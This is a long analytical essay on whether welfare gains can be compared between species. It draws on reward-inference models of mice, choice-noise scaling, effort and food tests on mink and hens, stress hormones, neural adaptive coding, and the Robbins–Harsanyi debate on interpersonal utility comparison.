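Their reward maps also describe cohorts, not individual mice. They grouped similar trajectories from the ten animals in each cohort and fitted a single set of maps to 80% of those trajectories. Pooling can make choices look noisier than any one animal's. If five mice always went left and five always went right, the pooled rate of going left would be 50%, and the model would give the two sides equal rewards even though every mouse had a firm preference.

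Zhu and colleagues calculate rewards directly from the logarithms of the choice probabilities. They noted that allowing more goals did not improve Ashwood and colleagues' model for the non-thirsty mice, and suggested that these mice may behave more randomly because they have little motivation to find water. This is a reasonable guess, but a model without a separate temperature can't distinguish weak motivation from random behaviour.

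Their other experiment shows how much the predictability of an animal's choices can vary. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters switched which spout gave water once a mouse was mostly choosing correctly. Zhu and colleagues sorted the trials from 64 sessions into three modes, and the mice chose correctly 86% of the time in "exploitation", 64% when "disengaged" and 56% in "exploration". If we treated each trial as a simple choice between a right and a wrong spout, the log-odds would be 1.8 for exploitation and 0.6 for disengagement. If we then read those numbers as rewards, getting the right spout would be worth three times as much to a mouse in the first mode as in the second. Perhaps it is, or perhaps a disengaged mouse wants the water just as much but is less attentive. The exploring mice tended to pick the side opposite to their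 last choice, whether or not that choice had given them water, so much of their low accuracy comes from a regular rule that a simpler model would have counted as noise.

Ke and colleagues rescale each reward map to run from 0 to 1 for display. In the map for exploring, leaving the water port scores 1.0, arriving there from elsewhere 0.7 and staying there 0.4. This order makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The scores show the order and spacing of rewards within one goal. The best outcomes in the water and home maps both score 1, so the maps can't show which the mice wanted more.

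Zhang and colleagues describe leaders' and followers' rewards with the same features and fit only the weights separately, but the sizes of those weights still can't be compared directly. Their model starts with a separate parameter for how reliably each animal picks the better action, but the fitting procedure folds that parameter into an assumed temperature. If all of a follower's weights were half the leader's, the follower might care half as much or choose twice as noisily. Zhang and colleagues look for a set of rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to have found the animals' true rewards.

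These studies also leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined. For example, Zhu and colleagues' equations leave one constant free in every state, and the researchers use least squares to obtain a solution.

No published study seems to compare the size of inferred rewards across species. Ke and colleagues list earlier work on pigeons in flocks, rats before and after training, and shearwaters, which are seabirds. Each study covers a single species. Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) found that male and female shearwaters prefer different migration routes, but not whether one sex cares more about its route. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) applies one method to mice in a maze and macaques that draw, to find components of movement that an animal reuses. The model gives entropy a weight of 1 throughout, so any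 reward it assigned would be in units of macaque noise for a macaque and mouse noise for a mouse.

### The same confound in shoppers and in learning

Economists and market researchers encountered this problem decades ago, because they use the same formula. In a *multinomial logit* model, the utility of each product to a shopper is the sum of a systematic part, which might rise with quality and fall with price, and a random error. The shopper buys the product with the highest utility. Under the usual assumption about the distribution of the errors, the purchase probabilities follow the softmax, and each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28λ. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter* that users of these models often overlook that the unit of utility is inversely related to the variance of the error.

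The model might give one group of shoppers a weight of 2 for quality and −1 for price, and a second group 1 and −0.5. The second group's weights are all half as large, which is what we would see if both groups had the same tastes but the second group's choices were twice as noisy. The smaller weights therefore don't show that the second group cares less about quality or price. Noise doesn't affect the ratio between the weights, so we can still say that quality counts twice as much as price within each group.

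*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes comes from scaling all of a person's weights up or down together, and compares models with and without such scaling on ten data sets. Under this argument, people with small weights choose more randomly. That interpretation holds tastes fixed and lets the noise vary. If the noise were held fixed instead, small weights would mean that these people care less about everything, and the predicted purchases would be the same.

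One might hope that watching an animal learn would separate the two, since learning reveals how it responds to each reward as it comes. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, describe the basic model that researchers use for this. After each trial the animal updates the value x of every option:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + α(βu(t) − x(t − 1))

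Here u(t) is 1 for an option that the animal chose and was rewarded for, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α sets how fast values change, and β is the animal's sensitivity to reward. The animal's choice probabilities are a softmax of the values, with no temperature parameter.

Suppose an animal's reward sensitivity, β, is 3 and the left spout has delivered reward many times in a row. The value of the left spout approaches 3, the value of the right one stays near 0, and the animal chooses left about 95% of the time. If β is 6 and the softmax temperature is 2 instead of 1, every value doubles but the softmax halves it, so the choice probabilities are the same on every trial. We can estimate the learning rate, α, from the learning curve because a fast learner changes its choices sooner, but we can estimate only the ratio of β to the noise. A model with a separate β for each option can show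 that one spout's reward counts twice as much as another's for the same animal, because the noise cancels. But a larger fitted β in one animal than in another shows only that its choices are steadier, which could reflect either greater sensitivity or less noise.

### What equal noise would require

We could turn noise units into a common unit by assuming that λ is the same for every animal. This assumption is simple and appears to treat the animals alike. The resulting unit also doesn't depend on which outcomes are on the list, so adding a fifth kind of housing doesn't change the differences between the other four. The assumption may be close to the truth for two mice of the same strain, raised together and tested in the same box.

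Comparing these estimates across animals requires that a given difference in reward sway every animal's choices equally. But λ reflects everything that makes choices look random. An animal may misjudge which option is which, know which is which but slip on the way, try the worse option to see whether it has changed, or be more or less hungry than on the last trial. All of these lower the estimated rewards, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong in a chicken and a pig.

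Because perception affects choices, the unit of a reward estimate depends on the test apparatus as well as on the animal. Suppose a hen picks the door to the litter 88% of the time in bright light but only 73% of the time in dim light, because in dim light she confuses the doors. Her estimated preference for litter falls from 2 to 1, although neither the hen nor the litter has changed. If we add her rewards to a pig's, testing her in bright rather than dim light doubles her influence on the result. Assuming "equal noise" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the lighting in which the hens were tested.

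Accidental choices limit how large an estimated reward difference can be. If a pig ends up in the wrong pen 2% of the time however bad that pen is, it can't choose the better one more than 98% of the time, so the estimated difference can't exceed log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. Mild dislike of a pen and terror of it would both be estimated below that number. Clumsy animals and animals with poor eyesight would systematically get small reward estimates and a small share of the budget.

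Exploration also raises the question of whether λ describes mistakes at all. In Cao and colleagues' model, the agent receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice at each step. An even choice between two actions has entropy log 2, so it adds about 0.69λ. Taken literally, λ is how much reward the animal would give up for one more unit of entropy, and the equal-noise assumption means that every species values variety equally. On the more usual reading, λ is the typical size of an animal's errors. Both readings predict the same choices, but the equal-noise assumption would need quite different evidence under each.

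The noise also depends on the researchers' model, because whatever the model leaves out ends up in λ. Ke and colleagues predicted the mice's movements in the maze better once they allowed for where a mouse had just been, and some of what earlier models had counted as randomness turned out to follow a pattern. Estimated rewards tend to grow when a model explains more of the behaviour, by the inverse relation that Swait and Louviere describe. Mice, which many laboratories study with elaborate models, would then tend to get larger reward estimates than lungfish just because people understand mice better.

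Researchers could reduce or correct for some of the randomness in animals' choices by lighting every test room well, measuring how often an animal errs when the options are easy to tell apart, and fitting a separate model to each animal. But an animal may choose more carefully when more is at stake, so a low error rate could reflect either good eyesight or strong motivation. Some randomness would also remain after these corrections, and researchers would still have to assume that one unit of it is worth the same to a chicken and a pig.

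### The chicken and the pig in noise units

Suppose researchers obtained the farm's two lists from softmax models with λ set to 1. The chicken's loss of 3 then means that she would choose the outdoor run over the cage with a perch about 95% of the time, and the pig's gain of 4 means that it would choose the group pen over the stall about 98% of the time. One chicken unit is now the chicken's λ and one pig unit is the pig's λ, which gives the exchange rate a definite meaning:

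w = λ_chicken / λ_pig

If the two are equal, w is 1, and moving the money to the pig is an improvement, by 4 to 3.

The margin depends on only a few choices. In a hundred choices each, we would expect the chicken to go against her preference about five times and the pig about twice. If the pig did so three more times, its estimated gain would drop to about 3 and the two sides would be level. More trials would fix that problem, but they would not rule out that the chicken's λ is larger than the pig's. If it is more than a third larger, w is above 4/3 and the move is a mistake. A poorly lit test room could lower her estimates by that much. In Zhu and colleagues' mice, the log-odds of a correct choice differed by a factor of three between two modes of the same animals, and we have no measurement of whether the gap between a chicken and a pig is larger or smaller.

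## Can food, work or brain activity serve as a common yardstick?

We can measure food in grams and the weight on a door in kilograms for both a chicken and a pig, but choice noise has no such fixed unit. If a gram of food, a unit of effort or a burst of brain activity were worth the same to both animals, we could express the chicken's loss and the pig's gain in that unit and calculate the exchange rate. Researchers have measured all three in animals, mostly to learn what a single species wants.

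### Making animals pay

An animal that walks freely into a pen with straw shows that it prefers straw, but not how strongly. To find out, researchers make the animal work for the straw by pushing a weighted door or pressing a lever many times. They vary the work required to see when the animal comes less often or gives up. Marian Dawkins, a biologist known for her work on hens, promoted this approach, which borrows from economics, in *From an animal's point of view* (1990). Food often serves as the reference because nobody doubts that animals need it.

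American mink on fur farms live in wire cages of about 0.9 by 0.4 by 0.3 metres. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested how hard mink would work for things that these cages lack. The manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes eight males and eight females, each living alone in a farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment led to a pool 1.5 metres long with 0.2 metres of water, and another to a raised platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel. Four held a second nest made of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to measure how much the mink wanted extra space itself. The researchers weighted the doors with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kg, using each weight for seven days.

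Mason and colleagues calculated the value of each compartment in four ways.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | Heaviest door the mink opens | Kilograms |
| Total expenditure | Door weight times visits, added up over the six weeks | Kilograms × visits |
| Consumer surplus | Area under the curve of price against visits | Kilograms × visits |
| Price elasticity | Slope of the same curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale | None |

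The pool ranked first on all four measures. The mink put the most total effort into reaching it, opened heavier doors for it than for anything else, and cut their visits to it least as the doors got heavier. Farmers had bred their line in captivity for over seventy generations, yet they still wanted to swim. They had unlimited food, so hunger doesn't explain this.

The four measures can disagree. Suppose a mink visits a compartment 40 times a day when the door weighs 0.25 kg and 30 times when it weighs 1 kg. The elasticity is log(30/40)/log(1/0.25), or about −0.21, which economists would call inelastic. But if the compartment is the raised platform, the mink also has to climb. If the climb is as tiring as another kilogram on the door, the total effort rises only from the equivalent of 1.25 kg to 2 kg, and the elasticity is −0.61. In *Using economic techniques*, a summary of four years of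 research with doors that weighed up to about 2 kg, Mason reports that the four measures agreed well but that a resource's baseline cost influenced its elasticity.

Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The value of environmental resources to domestic hens*, measured how hard hens worked at a door to reach a nest box before laying, and how hard the same birds worked to get back to food after four hours without it. About 40 minutes before laying, the hens worked as hard for the nest as for the food, and 20 minutes before laying they worked about twice as hard for the nest. A hen's desire for a nest therefore changes during the day, which a single figure for the nest's value would hide.

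These experiments show more than a free choice could. They show that mink want the pool more than the hay nest, and that a hen about to lay wants a nest at least as much as a moderately hungry hen wants food. By testing enough door weights, we can also estimate how many times more an animal wants one reward than another, provided that two kilograms on the door are twice as bad for it as one. That assumption is doubtful near the limit of the animal's strength, where the last quarter of a kilogram may be much harder than the first.

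### What the price leaves out

Suppose reaching a resource is worth u to an animal, and each kilogram on the door costs it c. The animal pushes as long as u is larger than c times the weight, so the heaviest door it will open weighs:

p = u/c

We can measure p. If we double both u and c, p stays the same, so an animal that cares twice as much about everything, including effort, opens exactly the same doors. For a chicken and a pig:

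u_chicken / u_pig = (p_chicken / p_pig) × (c_chicken / c_pig)

The doors give us p_chicken/p_pig, but we also need c_chicken/c_pig, which is how bad a kilogram of pushing is for the chicken compared with the pig. Finding that second ratio requires comparing rewards between the two animals, which is what we wanted to use the doors to do.

Measuring rewards in food leads to the same problem. If a chicken gives up 20 grams of grain to keep her litter and a pig gives up 200 grams to keep its straw, we know what the bedding is worth to each animal in grams of grain. The pig's straw is worth ten times as much as the chicken's litter only if a gram of grain is worth the same to both.

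Elasticity has no unit. Doubling every weight leaves the slope on logarithmic axes unchanged, so we could compare a hen's elasticity with a pig's without worrying about kilograms. But elasticity describes how firmly an animal holds on to its usual amount of something, which is different from how much it gains. Shoppers buy nearly as much salt when the price doubles, because they need little of it and it costs next to nothing. They may care far more about holidays, which they give up more readily when prices rise. Doubling u and c also leaves elasticity unchanged, because it changes none of an animal's visits.

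### Correcting for body size

A door weighted with a kilogram is harder to open for a 2 kg chicken than for a 100 kg pig. The problem arises even within a species. In the mink experiment, males and females faced the same weights, although male mink are much heavier. The obvious remedy is to adjust the load for the animal's size, but there are several ways to do so.

Suppose, using invented energy figures throughout, that the chicken would spend up to 30 kilojoules a day to keep the barn with the outdoor run instead of the cage with a perch, and the pig would spend up to 400 kilojoules to move from the stall to the group pen. We could compare the raw amounts, divide each by the animal's body weight, or divide each by its daily energy use. As a rule of thumb, an animal's energy use rises with its weight to the power of three quarters. The pig is 50 times as heavy as the chicken, so it uses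 about 50^0.75, or 19, times as much energy. If the chicken uses 1,000 kilojoules a day, the pig uses about 19,000.

| What we treat as worth the same to both | Chicken's loss | Pig's gain | Exchange rate w | Should the farmer move the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kilojoule | 30 kJ | 400 kJ | 0.1 | Yes |
| One kilojoule per kg of body weight | 15 kJ/kg | 4 kJ/kg | 5 | No |
| One per cent of daily energy | 3% | 2.1% | 1.9 | No |

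In the bottom row, the chicken's 3% divided by her loss of 3 units is 1% per unit, and the pig's 2.1% divided by its gain of 4 units is about 0.53% per unit. One chicken unit then matches about 1.9 pig units, so w is about 1.9, which is above the threshold of 4/3. The animals did the same things in every row, so the fifty-fold difference in w comes entirely from our choice of what to hold equal.

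Of the three, the share of daily energy has the best argument for it. An animal that wastes 3% of its energy has 3% less for growing, keeping warm and raising young, whatever its size. If natural selection has shaped how much animals mind effort, it might have made losing the same share equally unpleasant for all of them. But selection acts on what animals do, and a chicken whose feelings were all ten times as intense would make the same trade-offs and leave the same number of chicks. The argument therefore supports using energy shares to predict when an animal will stop pushing, but it doesn't show that animals of two species feel the same when they stop.

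There is also a practical problem, because the energy needed to open the doors may not be what deters the mink. If opening a 1.25 kg door lifts the weight by 10 centimetres, it takes about 1.2 joules of mechanical work. A mink that did this a hundred times a day would use around 120 joules, or several times that counting heat lost in the muscles, out of several hundred thousand in its food. A mink that stops visiting a compartment because of the weight can't be doing so to save energy. It may dislike the strain, the door pressing on its back, or the time it takes. A correction based on daily energy would then adjust for something that hardly matters to the animal.

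### Hunger changes the value of food

Another weakness of food as a yardstick is that its value to the same animal changes over a few hours. A hen who has just eaten might give up 20 grams of grain to keep her litter, but only 5 grams after a day without food. Measured in grain, the litter has lost three quarters of its value. She probably likes it about as much as before, and each gram of grain now matters about four times as much to her.

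Farmers add to this difficulty by restricting the feed of breeding sows and the parent birds of meat chickens, which would otherwise grow too fat. Many of these animals are hungry for much of the day. If we measured everything in grams of food, the hungriest animals would appear to care least about their bedding, nests and space. A charity that used this measure would direct money away from them because of their hunger, which itself makes their lives worse.

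Researchers can standardise hunger within a species by testing every animal after the same number of hours without food, but the same fast depletes different species to different degrees. If reserves grow in proportion to weight and energy use grows with weight to the power of three quarters, then the time an animal can last without food grows with weight to the power of one quarter. Our pig weighs 50 times as much as our chicken, so it can last about 2.7 times as long (50^0.25). The four hours that Cooper and Appleby's hens went without food would correspond to about eleven hours for the pig. On this rough model the two animals would be equally depleted, but the pig might mind that state more or less than the chicken does.

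Food and effort can be tested against each other, because if both were common yardsticks, they would have to give the same answer. Suppose the chicken would either do 30 kilojoules of work or give up 15 grams of grain to keep her run, and the pig would either do 400 kilojoules of work or give up 50 grams of grain for its pen. Measured in work, the pig's gain is about 13 times the chicken's loss, but measured in grain it is only about 3.3 times. Behaviour alone therefore shows that at least one of the yardsticks is wrong. Agreement would not show that either yardstick was right, though. If work and grain had both given a ratio of 13, they would still do so if everything, including grain and effort, mattered twice as much to the chicken.

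### Stress hormones

Measurements of hormones or brain activity could, in principle, distinguish between two hens that behave identically. Someone who believes that w is 1 and someone who believes that it is 2 might therefore expect different measurements, even though they expect the same choices. But they would first have to agree on how strong a feeling goes with a given reading.

Mason and colleagues blocked the minks' access to the pool, the hay nest, the empty compartment or the food for 24 hours each, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of seven males and seven females. Cortisol rose above its usual level by 50.0% without food (standard error 16.1 percentage points) and by 33.8% without the pool (standard error 11.2). It didn't rise when the mink lost the nest or the empty compartment. The summary in *Using economic techniques* adds that the effort the mink made to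 get through the door to a resource predicted their hormone response to losing it, which is good evidence that both measures reflect how much the mink wanted each resource.

*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes the responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable. But with 14 animals and errors of this size, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, so it doesn't show that a day without swimming is as bad as a day without food. Cortisol also helps the body release energy. Mink whose activity rose more without the pool had larger rises in cortisol (a correlation of 0.70), so pacing may have caused some of the increase, rather than distress itself.

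Hormone levels are even harder to compare across species. The main stress hormone is corticosterone in birds but cortisol in pigs, so comparing a chicken with a pig means comparing different molecules. We could compare percentage changes instead, but those depend on each animal's usual level. According to Mason and Mendl (1993), tethering lowers the corticosteroid response in bulls and raises it in pigs, but this probably doesn't mean that bulls enjoy being tethered.

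### Rewards from behaviour and dopamine in the brain

Brain recordings are closer to whatever produces an animal's choices. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the study of mice in an open arena, makes the most direct comparison between such recordings and inferred rewards. A depth camera filmed the mice, and software divided their movements into short units such as grooming or sniffing. In the model, the current unit was the state and the next unit was the action, with ten of each. For 159 sequences, the researchers also had a trace of dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in choosing movements. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) had already used dopamine as the reward for a simulated animal, which then moved between units much as the mice did.

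Most methods infer one number for the reward of each action. One method instead inferred a distribution, because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats an action. The average inferred rewards had a correlation of around 0.3 with average dopamine levels, higher than for methods that assume a fixed reward. That is interesting for a method that used only the mice's movements, but a linear relation would account for only about 9% of the variation in average dopamine.

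The inferred distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions in shape, partly because the researchers designed the model to allow for skewed rewards. They did so because neuroscientists already knew that dopamine signals are skewed, and the symmetrical version of the model matched less well.

The researchers' choices also set the size of the inferred rewards. They start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which rewards are likely, and they clip rewards to a fixed range. If they used the same prior and range for two mice, the inferred rewards would come out on similar scales whether or not the mice cared equally.

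Measuring dopamine directly, instead of inferring rewards, doesn't easily give us a common unit, even for two mice. Researchers usually track dopamine with a fluorescent sensor, and its brightness depends on how much of the sensor an animal's cells produce and exactly where the optical fibre sits, so we would have to calibrate the recordings before comparing them. Better instruments could reduce this problem. A more basic difficulty is that the response of dopamine neurons to a given reward isn't fixed.

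### Neurons that adjust to what is on offer

A nerve cell can fire only up to a certain rate, but an animal may have to distinguish between two crumbs in the morning and between two large meals in the evening. Reward neurons deal with this by adjusting their sensitivity, which neuroscientists call *adaptive coding*. In *Adaptive coding of reward value by dopamine neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys while pictures on a screen signalled which two amounts of liquid might follow. The neurons responded to how far the amount differed from what the monkey expected, so the same amount could raise firing after one picture and lower it after another. The neurons also became less sensitive when the two possible amounts were further apart, so they distinguished a small difference about as well as a large one.

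Padoa-Schioppa (2009), in *Range-adapting representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found something similar in a region behind the forehead that is active when monkeys choose between juices. The more widely the values on offer varied in a session, the less the neurons' firing changed for each unit of value. In the simplest case, a neuron uses its whole range of firing for whatever range of rewards the animal faces:

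extra firing = F × (reward − lowest reward on offer) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose F, the neuron's maximum extra firing, is 20 spikes per second in both the chicken and the pig, and each animal has experienced all four of its kinds of housing. The chicken's rewards run from 0 to 4, so each unit adds 5 spikes per second, and going from 4 to 1 loses 15. The pig's rewards run from 0 to 10, so each unit adds 2 spikes per second, and going from 0 to 4 gains 8. If we treat one spike as worth the same to both animals, w is 2.5 and the farmer should leave the money with the chicken.

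If we then remove the straw pen and the outdoor paddock and test the pig with only the stall and the group pen, its rewards run from 0 to 4. Each unit now adds 5 spikes, and moving to the group pen adds 20. The exchange rate becomes 1, so the farmer should move the money, even though the pig, the stall and the group pen haven't changed.

We can't make both animals' neurons adapt to the same degree by testing them over equally wide ranges of reward, because to know that a range of housing is as wide for a chicken as for a pig, we would already need a way to compare their rewards. Testing each animal over everything it could ever experience would keep the range from changing between tests, but it would also give every animal's best outcome the same firing rate. Whether to rescale rewards so that those outcomes count as equally good is an ethical question, which we can't answer by recording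 neurons.

Real neurons don't always adapt fully or immediately, so their firing may still carry some information about a reward's absolute size. A researcher could estimate how much by giving the same animal the same reward within several ranges of reward sizes. That would help correct one animal's readings from day to day. To compare two animals, we would still have to assume that the corrected signal means the same thing in both.

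### Comparing people's utilities from brain scans

A brain measure is easier to test in people, because they can describe their feelings and we have views about who gains more from what. If two people each receive 10,000 yen and one of them is poor, most of us would expect the poorer person to be more pleased. Kaosu Matsumori and colleagues use this example in *Developing technology for inter-personal comparison of pleasure and aspiration* (2023), a report on a project for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, and write that science has no method to confirm this expectation. They consider it impossible to compare people's utilities from behaviour alone, and plan to combine several measurements of the brain and body. In 2021 they identified brain regions whose activity tracks the difference between the utility a person gets and the utility the person expected.

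In the *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, Matsumori describes how he tried to compare the value of money to different people. Participants earned money in a brain scanner, and he measured how much the signal changed per yen in two regions involved in valuing rewards, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The change per yen was larger in people from lower-income households. In a separate experiment, people asked to act as impartial observers judged a yen to be worth about twice as much to people with household incomes up to the median as to people with incomes above it. The brain signals and the observers' judgments agreed in a statistical test.

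The comparison assumes that a given change in the signal represents the same amount of utility in everyone. Agreement with the observers gives this some support, since they hadn't seen the scans. But the result would be the same if each brain simply adapted to the sums its owner is used to. Someone who mostly handles small amounts would show a larger response per yen, just as the pig's neurons responded more strongly to the group pen when the range was narrow. We believe that the poorer person really does gain more because we know what money buys, such as a proper meal for one person and a slightly better wine for another. The observers could draw on that knowledge, so the common scale for the scanner readings comes from their judgement.

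Other results are mixed. Scientific American's *Money Talks* describes a University of Cambridge study in which poorer people learned faster than wealthier ones when the reward was a small sum. This fits Matsumori's finding, if faster learning means that the money mattered more. But Neuroscience News' *Wealth Shapes Brain's Reward Response* covers a study of children playing a game for money, in which those from poorer families showed less activity in the striatum. The researchers suggest that these children had adapted to less reliable rewards. Both findings may be correct, because children differ from adults and the striatum differs from the cortex. If we used activity in the striatum as the yardstick, though, we would have to conclude that winning money is worth less to a poor child than to a rich one. Most people would sooner reject the yardstick, because they already have an opinion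 about which child values the money more.

Matsumori's grant report also sets out a plan to measure the utilities of about 60 people in different economic circumstances and use the results to divide the payment for taking part among them. This is the farmer's budget problem with people instead of animals. The grant report is not a peer-reviewed paper, and JST's *Progress Report*, which covers a later stage of the wider project, still describes adding up people's pleasure as a goal.

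In *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization*, Alexander Soutschek and colleagues studied the person who makes the comparison. Participants watched other people choose, learned their preferences, and then picked options for the group. The researchers found that participants placed the others' preferences on a common scale, and that a pattern of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented it. This shows that people can make such comparisons and that we can trace how they do it, but the scale is in the observer's brain. The observed choices can't have determined the scale, so the participants must have added something of their own, perhaps the assumption that other people are much like themselves. A farmer who compares a chicken with a pig may well make a similar assumption, with less justification.

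### From one hen to distant species

Yardsticks work best within a single animal. If a hen opens a 1 kg door to a nest in the morning but only a 0.5 kg door in the afternoon, the door, her muscles and her brain are the same both times. Unless she is tired or unwell, we can reasonably conclude that she wants the nest more in the morning. Brain recordings are also easiest to interpret within one animal, because the sensor stays in place and the researcher can keep the range of rewards constant.

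Comparing two hens of the same strain requires more assumptions, but researchers can choose birds of equal weight, feed them alike and test them at the same time of day. Suppose the barn has room for only one of them, and one hen opens doors twice as heavy to get in and shows twice the rise in corticosterone when shut out. We would have some reason to give her the place. She might simply be stronger and more reactive, so researchers should also test how hard both hens push for ordinary food and how their hormones respond to handling. If the two hens respond alike in those tests, it becomes more likely that the first hen cares more about the barn.

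Among closely related species, researchers can look for the same signals in corresponding parts of the brain. JST's *Comprehensive understanding of utility representation in primate brain for interindividual comparison* (2023) describes work on how neurons in several areas of the primate reward system represent value and the strength of desire. The researchers also confirmed that feeding raises osmotic pressure, which reflects how concentrated the body's fluids are, and this rise makes an animal thirsty. Osmotic pressure has an advantage over grams of food as a yardstick, because mammals and birds of all sizes keep the concentration of their blood within similar narrow limits. We could therefore make a chicken and a pig equally short of water, in one physical sense, and see what each would give up for a drink. To get an exchange rate, we would still have to assume that being equally short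 of water is equally unpleasant for both.

Brain recordings offer less help with these two animals. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds don't have a layered cortex like a mammal's. A chicken has no orbitofrontal cortex, so researchers would have to decide which region does the same job before comparing firing rates. Counting neurons, a method used in some estimates of moral weight, avoids this choice but requires an assumption about how much feeling each extra neuron adds.

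Dopamine is present in both species and in insects, but it doesn't necessarily have the same function in all of them. In fruit flies, some dopamine neurons respond to reward and others to punishment, so more dopamine activity doesn't necessarily mean that the fly's situation has improved.

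## Is there a fact about whose reward is larger?

Grams of grain, door weights and firing rates give an exchange rate between a chicken and a pig only if we assume that one unit of the measure is worth the same to both. If there is a fact about how much each animal gains or loses, that assumption is true or false, even if nobody can find out which. If there is no such fact, setting w to 1 or 2 is a choice about how to treat the animals, and neither value can be wrong. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether such facts exist since the nineteenth century, but almost always about people.

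### Robbins and equal capacity

In 1871 the economist W. S. Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that we could never discover the difference if the ratio was the same for every feeling (reprinted in Levy and Peart 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). This is the same point as the algebra about multiplying all of an animal's rewards by a positive number. Jevons added that economists didn't need to compare minds, because a person weighs each motive only against other motives in the same mind. But the farmer does need to compare minds, to weigh the chicken's loss against the pig's gain.

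Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, used the same idea to attack the popular argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. As Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins replied in 1932 that a rich person could in principle get much more satisfaction from money than a poor one, and that nobody can test whose satisfaction is greater. We make such comparisons every day, but he regarded the assumptions behind them as conventions because they vary so much between times and places.

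In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins (1938) wanted economists to go on assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and found most political calculations that didn't treat people as equals "morally revolting". He only asked economists to state this assumption and admit that its justification was "more ethical than scientific". He described the practical consequences of his disagreement with his critic Roy Harrod as very slender. Many later writers took him to mean that comparisons between people are meaningless, and Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the 1938 article to correct that reading.

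Robbins illustrated this with a story about a Brahmin, a member of the highest Hindu caste, who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the man but didn't think that any demonstration could refute him. A farmer who claims that a pig is ten times as capable of happiness as a chicken is equally hard to refute. Most of us accept human equality on ethical grounds, which gives us a default for people, but we have no such default for chickens and pigs. On Robbins's view, the farmer can say that moving the money raises total welfare if w is 1, but can't present it as a finding that w is 1.

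We could still find out which value of w a particular farmer uses. Levy and Peart discuss a model by the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, in which a sympathetic person maximises their own utility plus a fraction of someone else's. We could estimate such fractions for the chicken and the pig from what the farmer buys for each. But the result would describe the farmer's sympathies, and a farmer who likes pigs would have a low w however much the chicken suffered.

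Scarantino describes several replies to Robbins. Harrod accepted that comparisons between people are vague, but thought it odd to ban them from economics, where so much else is conjecture. He has a point about extreme cases, since hardly anyone would take seriously the idea that Nero enjoyed the burning of Rome more than all the other Romans together minded it. In 1938, Terence Hutchison proposed defining comparisons by people's observable reactions to stimuli. We could compare a chicken and a pig this way once we agreed which reaction to measure, but the answer could depend on that choice.

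Two younger economists, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, tried to do without comparisons. Under their compensation principle, a change is advisable if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose, as before, that the pig would give up 50 grams of grain for the group pen and the chicken would accept 15 grams for losing her run. The pig could give the chicken 15 grams and still be 35 grams ahead, so the change passes. But the principle doesn't require the pig to compensate her, so the chicken may lose her run and get nothing. A very hungry pig might offer only 10 grams for the same pen, and then the change would fail. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Ian Little added in 1950 that preferring changes that pass is itself a value judgement.

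### Harsanyi and the chicken's point of view

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that comparisons between people are factual, although we often get them wrong. We make them by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To imagine how a teetotaller would feel about a bottle of wine, we have to set aside our own liking for wine. Harsanyi justified this method by assuming that similar causes produce similar minds, so two people with the same biology and history would feel the same in the same situation. Any difference between them must then come from their biology or history, which psychologists can study, at least in principle.

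The farmer could try imagining being the chicken. The farmer can learn from her behaviour that she likes scratching in litter, and can set aside a human's indifference to it. With enough experiments, the farmer could even get the proportions right and imagine a loss of 3 units out of 4. But to imagine how bad that feels, the farmer has to give the unit a size, and has only human feelings to use as a model. Someone who imagines both animals with human intensity assumes that they have equal capacities. Someone else might imagine the chicken's feelings as faint and the pig's as strong, even if both people understand the chicken's behaviour perfectly.

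Browning thinks that imagining ourselves in another's place is difficult even with other people and probably impossible with other species. Her judgement of whether a lungfish in a tank is better off than a lion on the grass would mostly reflect her own preferences. If two observers disagreed and could rely only on their imaginations, they would have no way to resolve the disagreement.

The assumption about causes is more promising because it doesn't depend on imagination. A pig's brain has much in common with a human's, and if we knew which features of the human brain make a feeling more intense, we could look for them in pigs. For chickens, whose brains are organised differently, we would also have to know whether other features can produce the same intensity.

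### A weighted sum without the weights

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that seems to support adding up welfare. Suppose that the chicken and the pig each choose between gambles by expected utility, that an impartial observer does so too, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever both animals are. The observer's ranking must then follow a weighted sum:

W = a × u_chicken + b × u_pig + c

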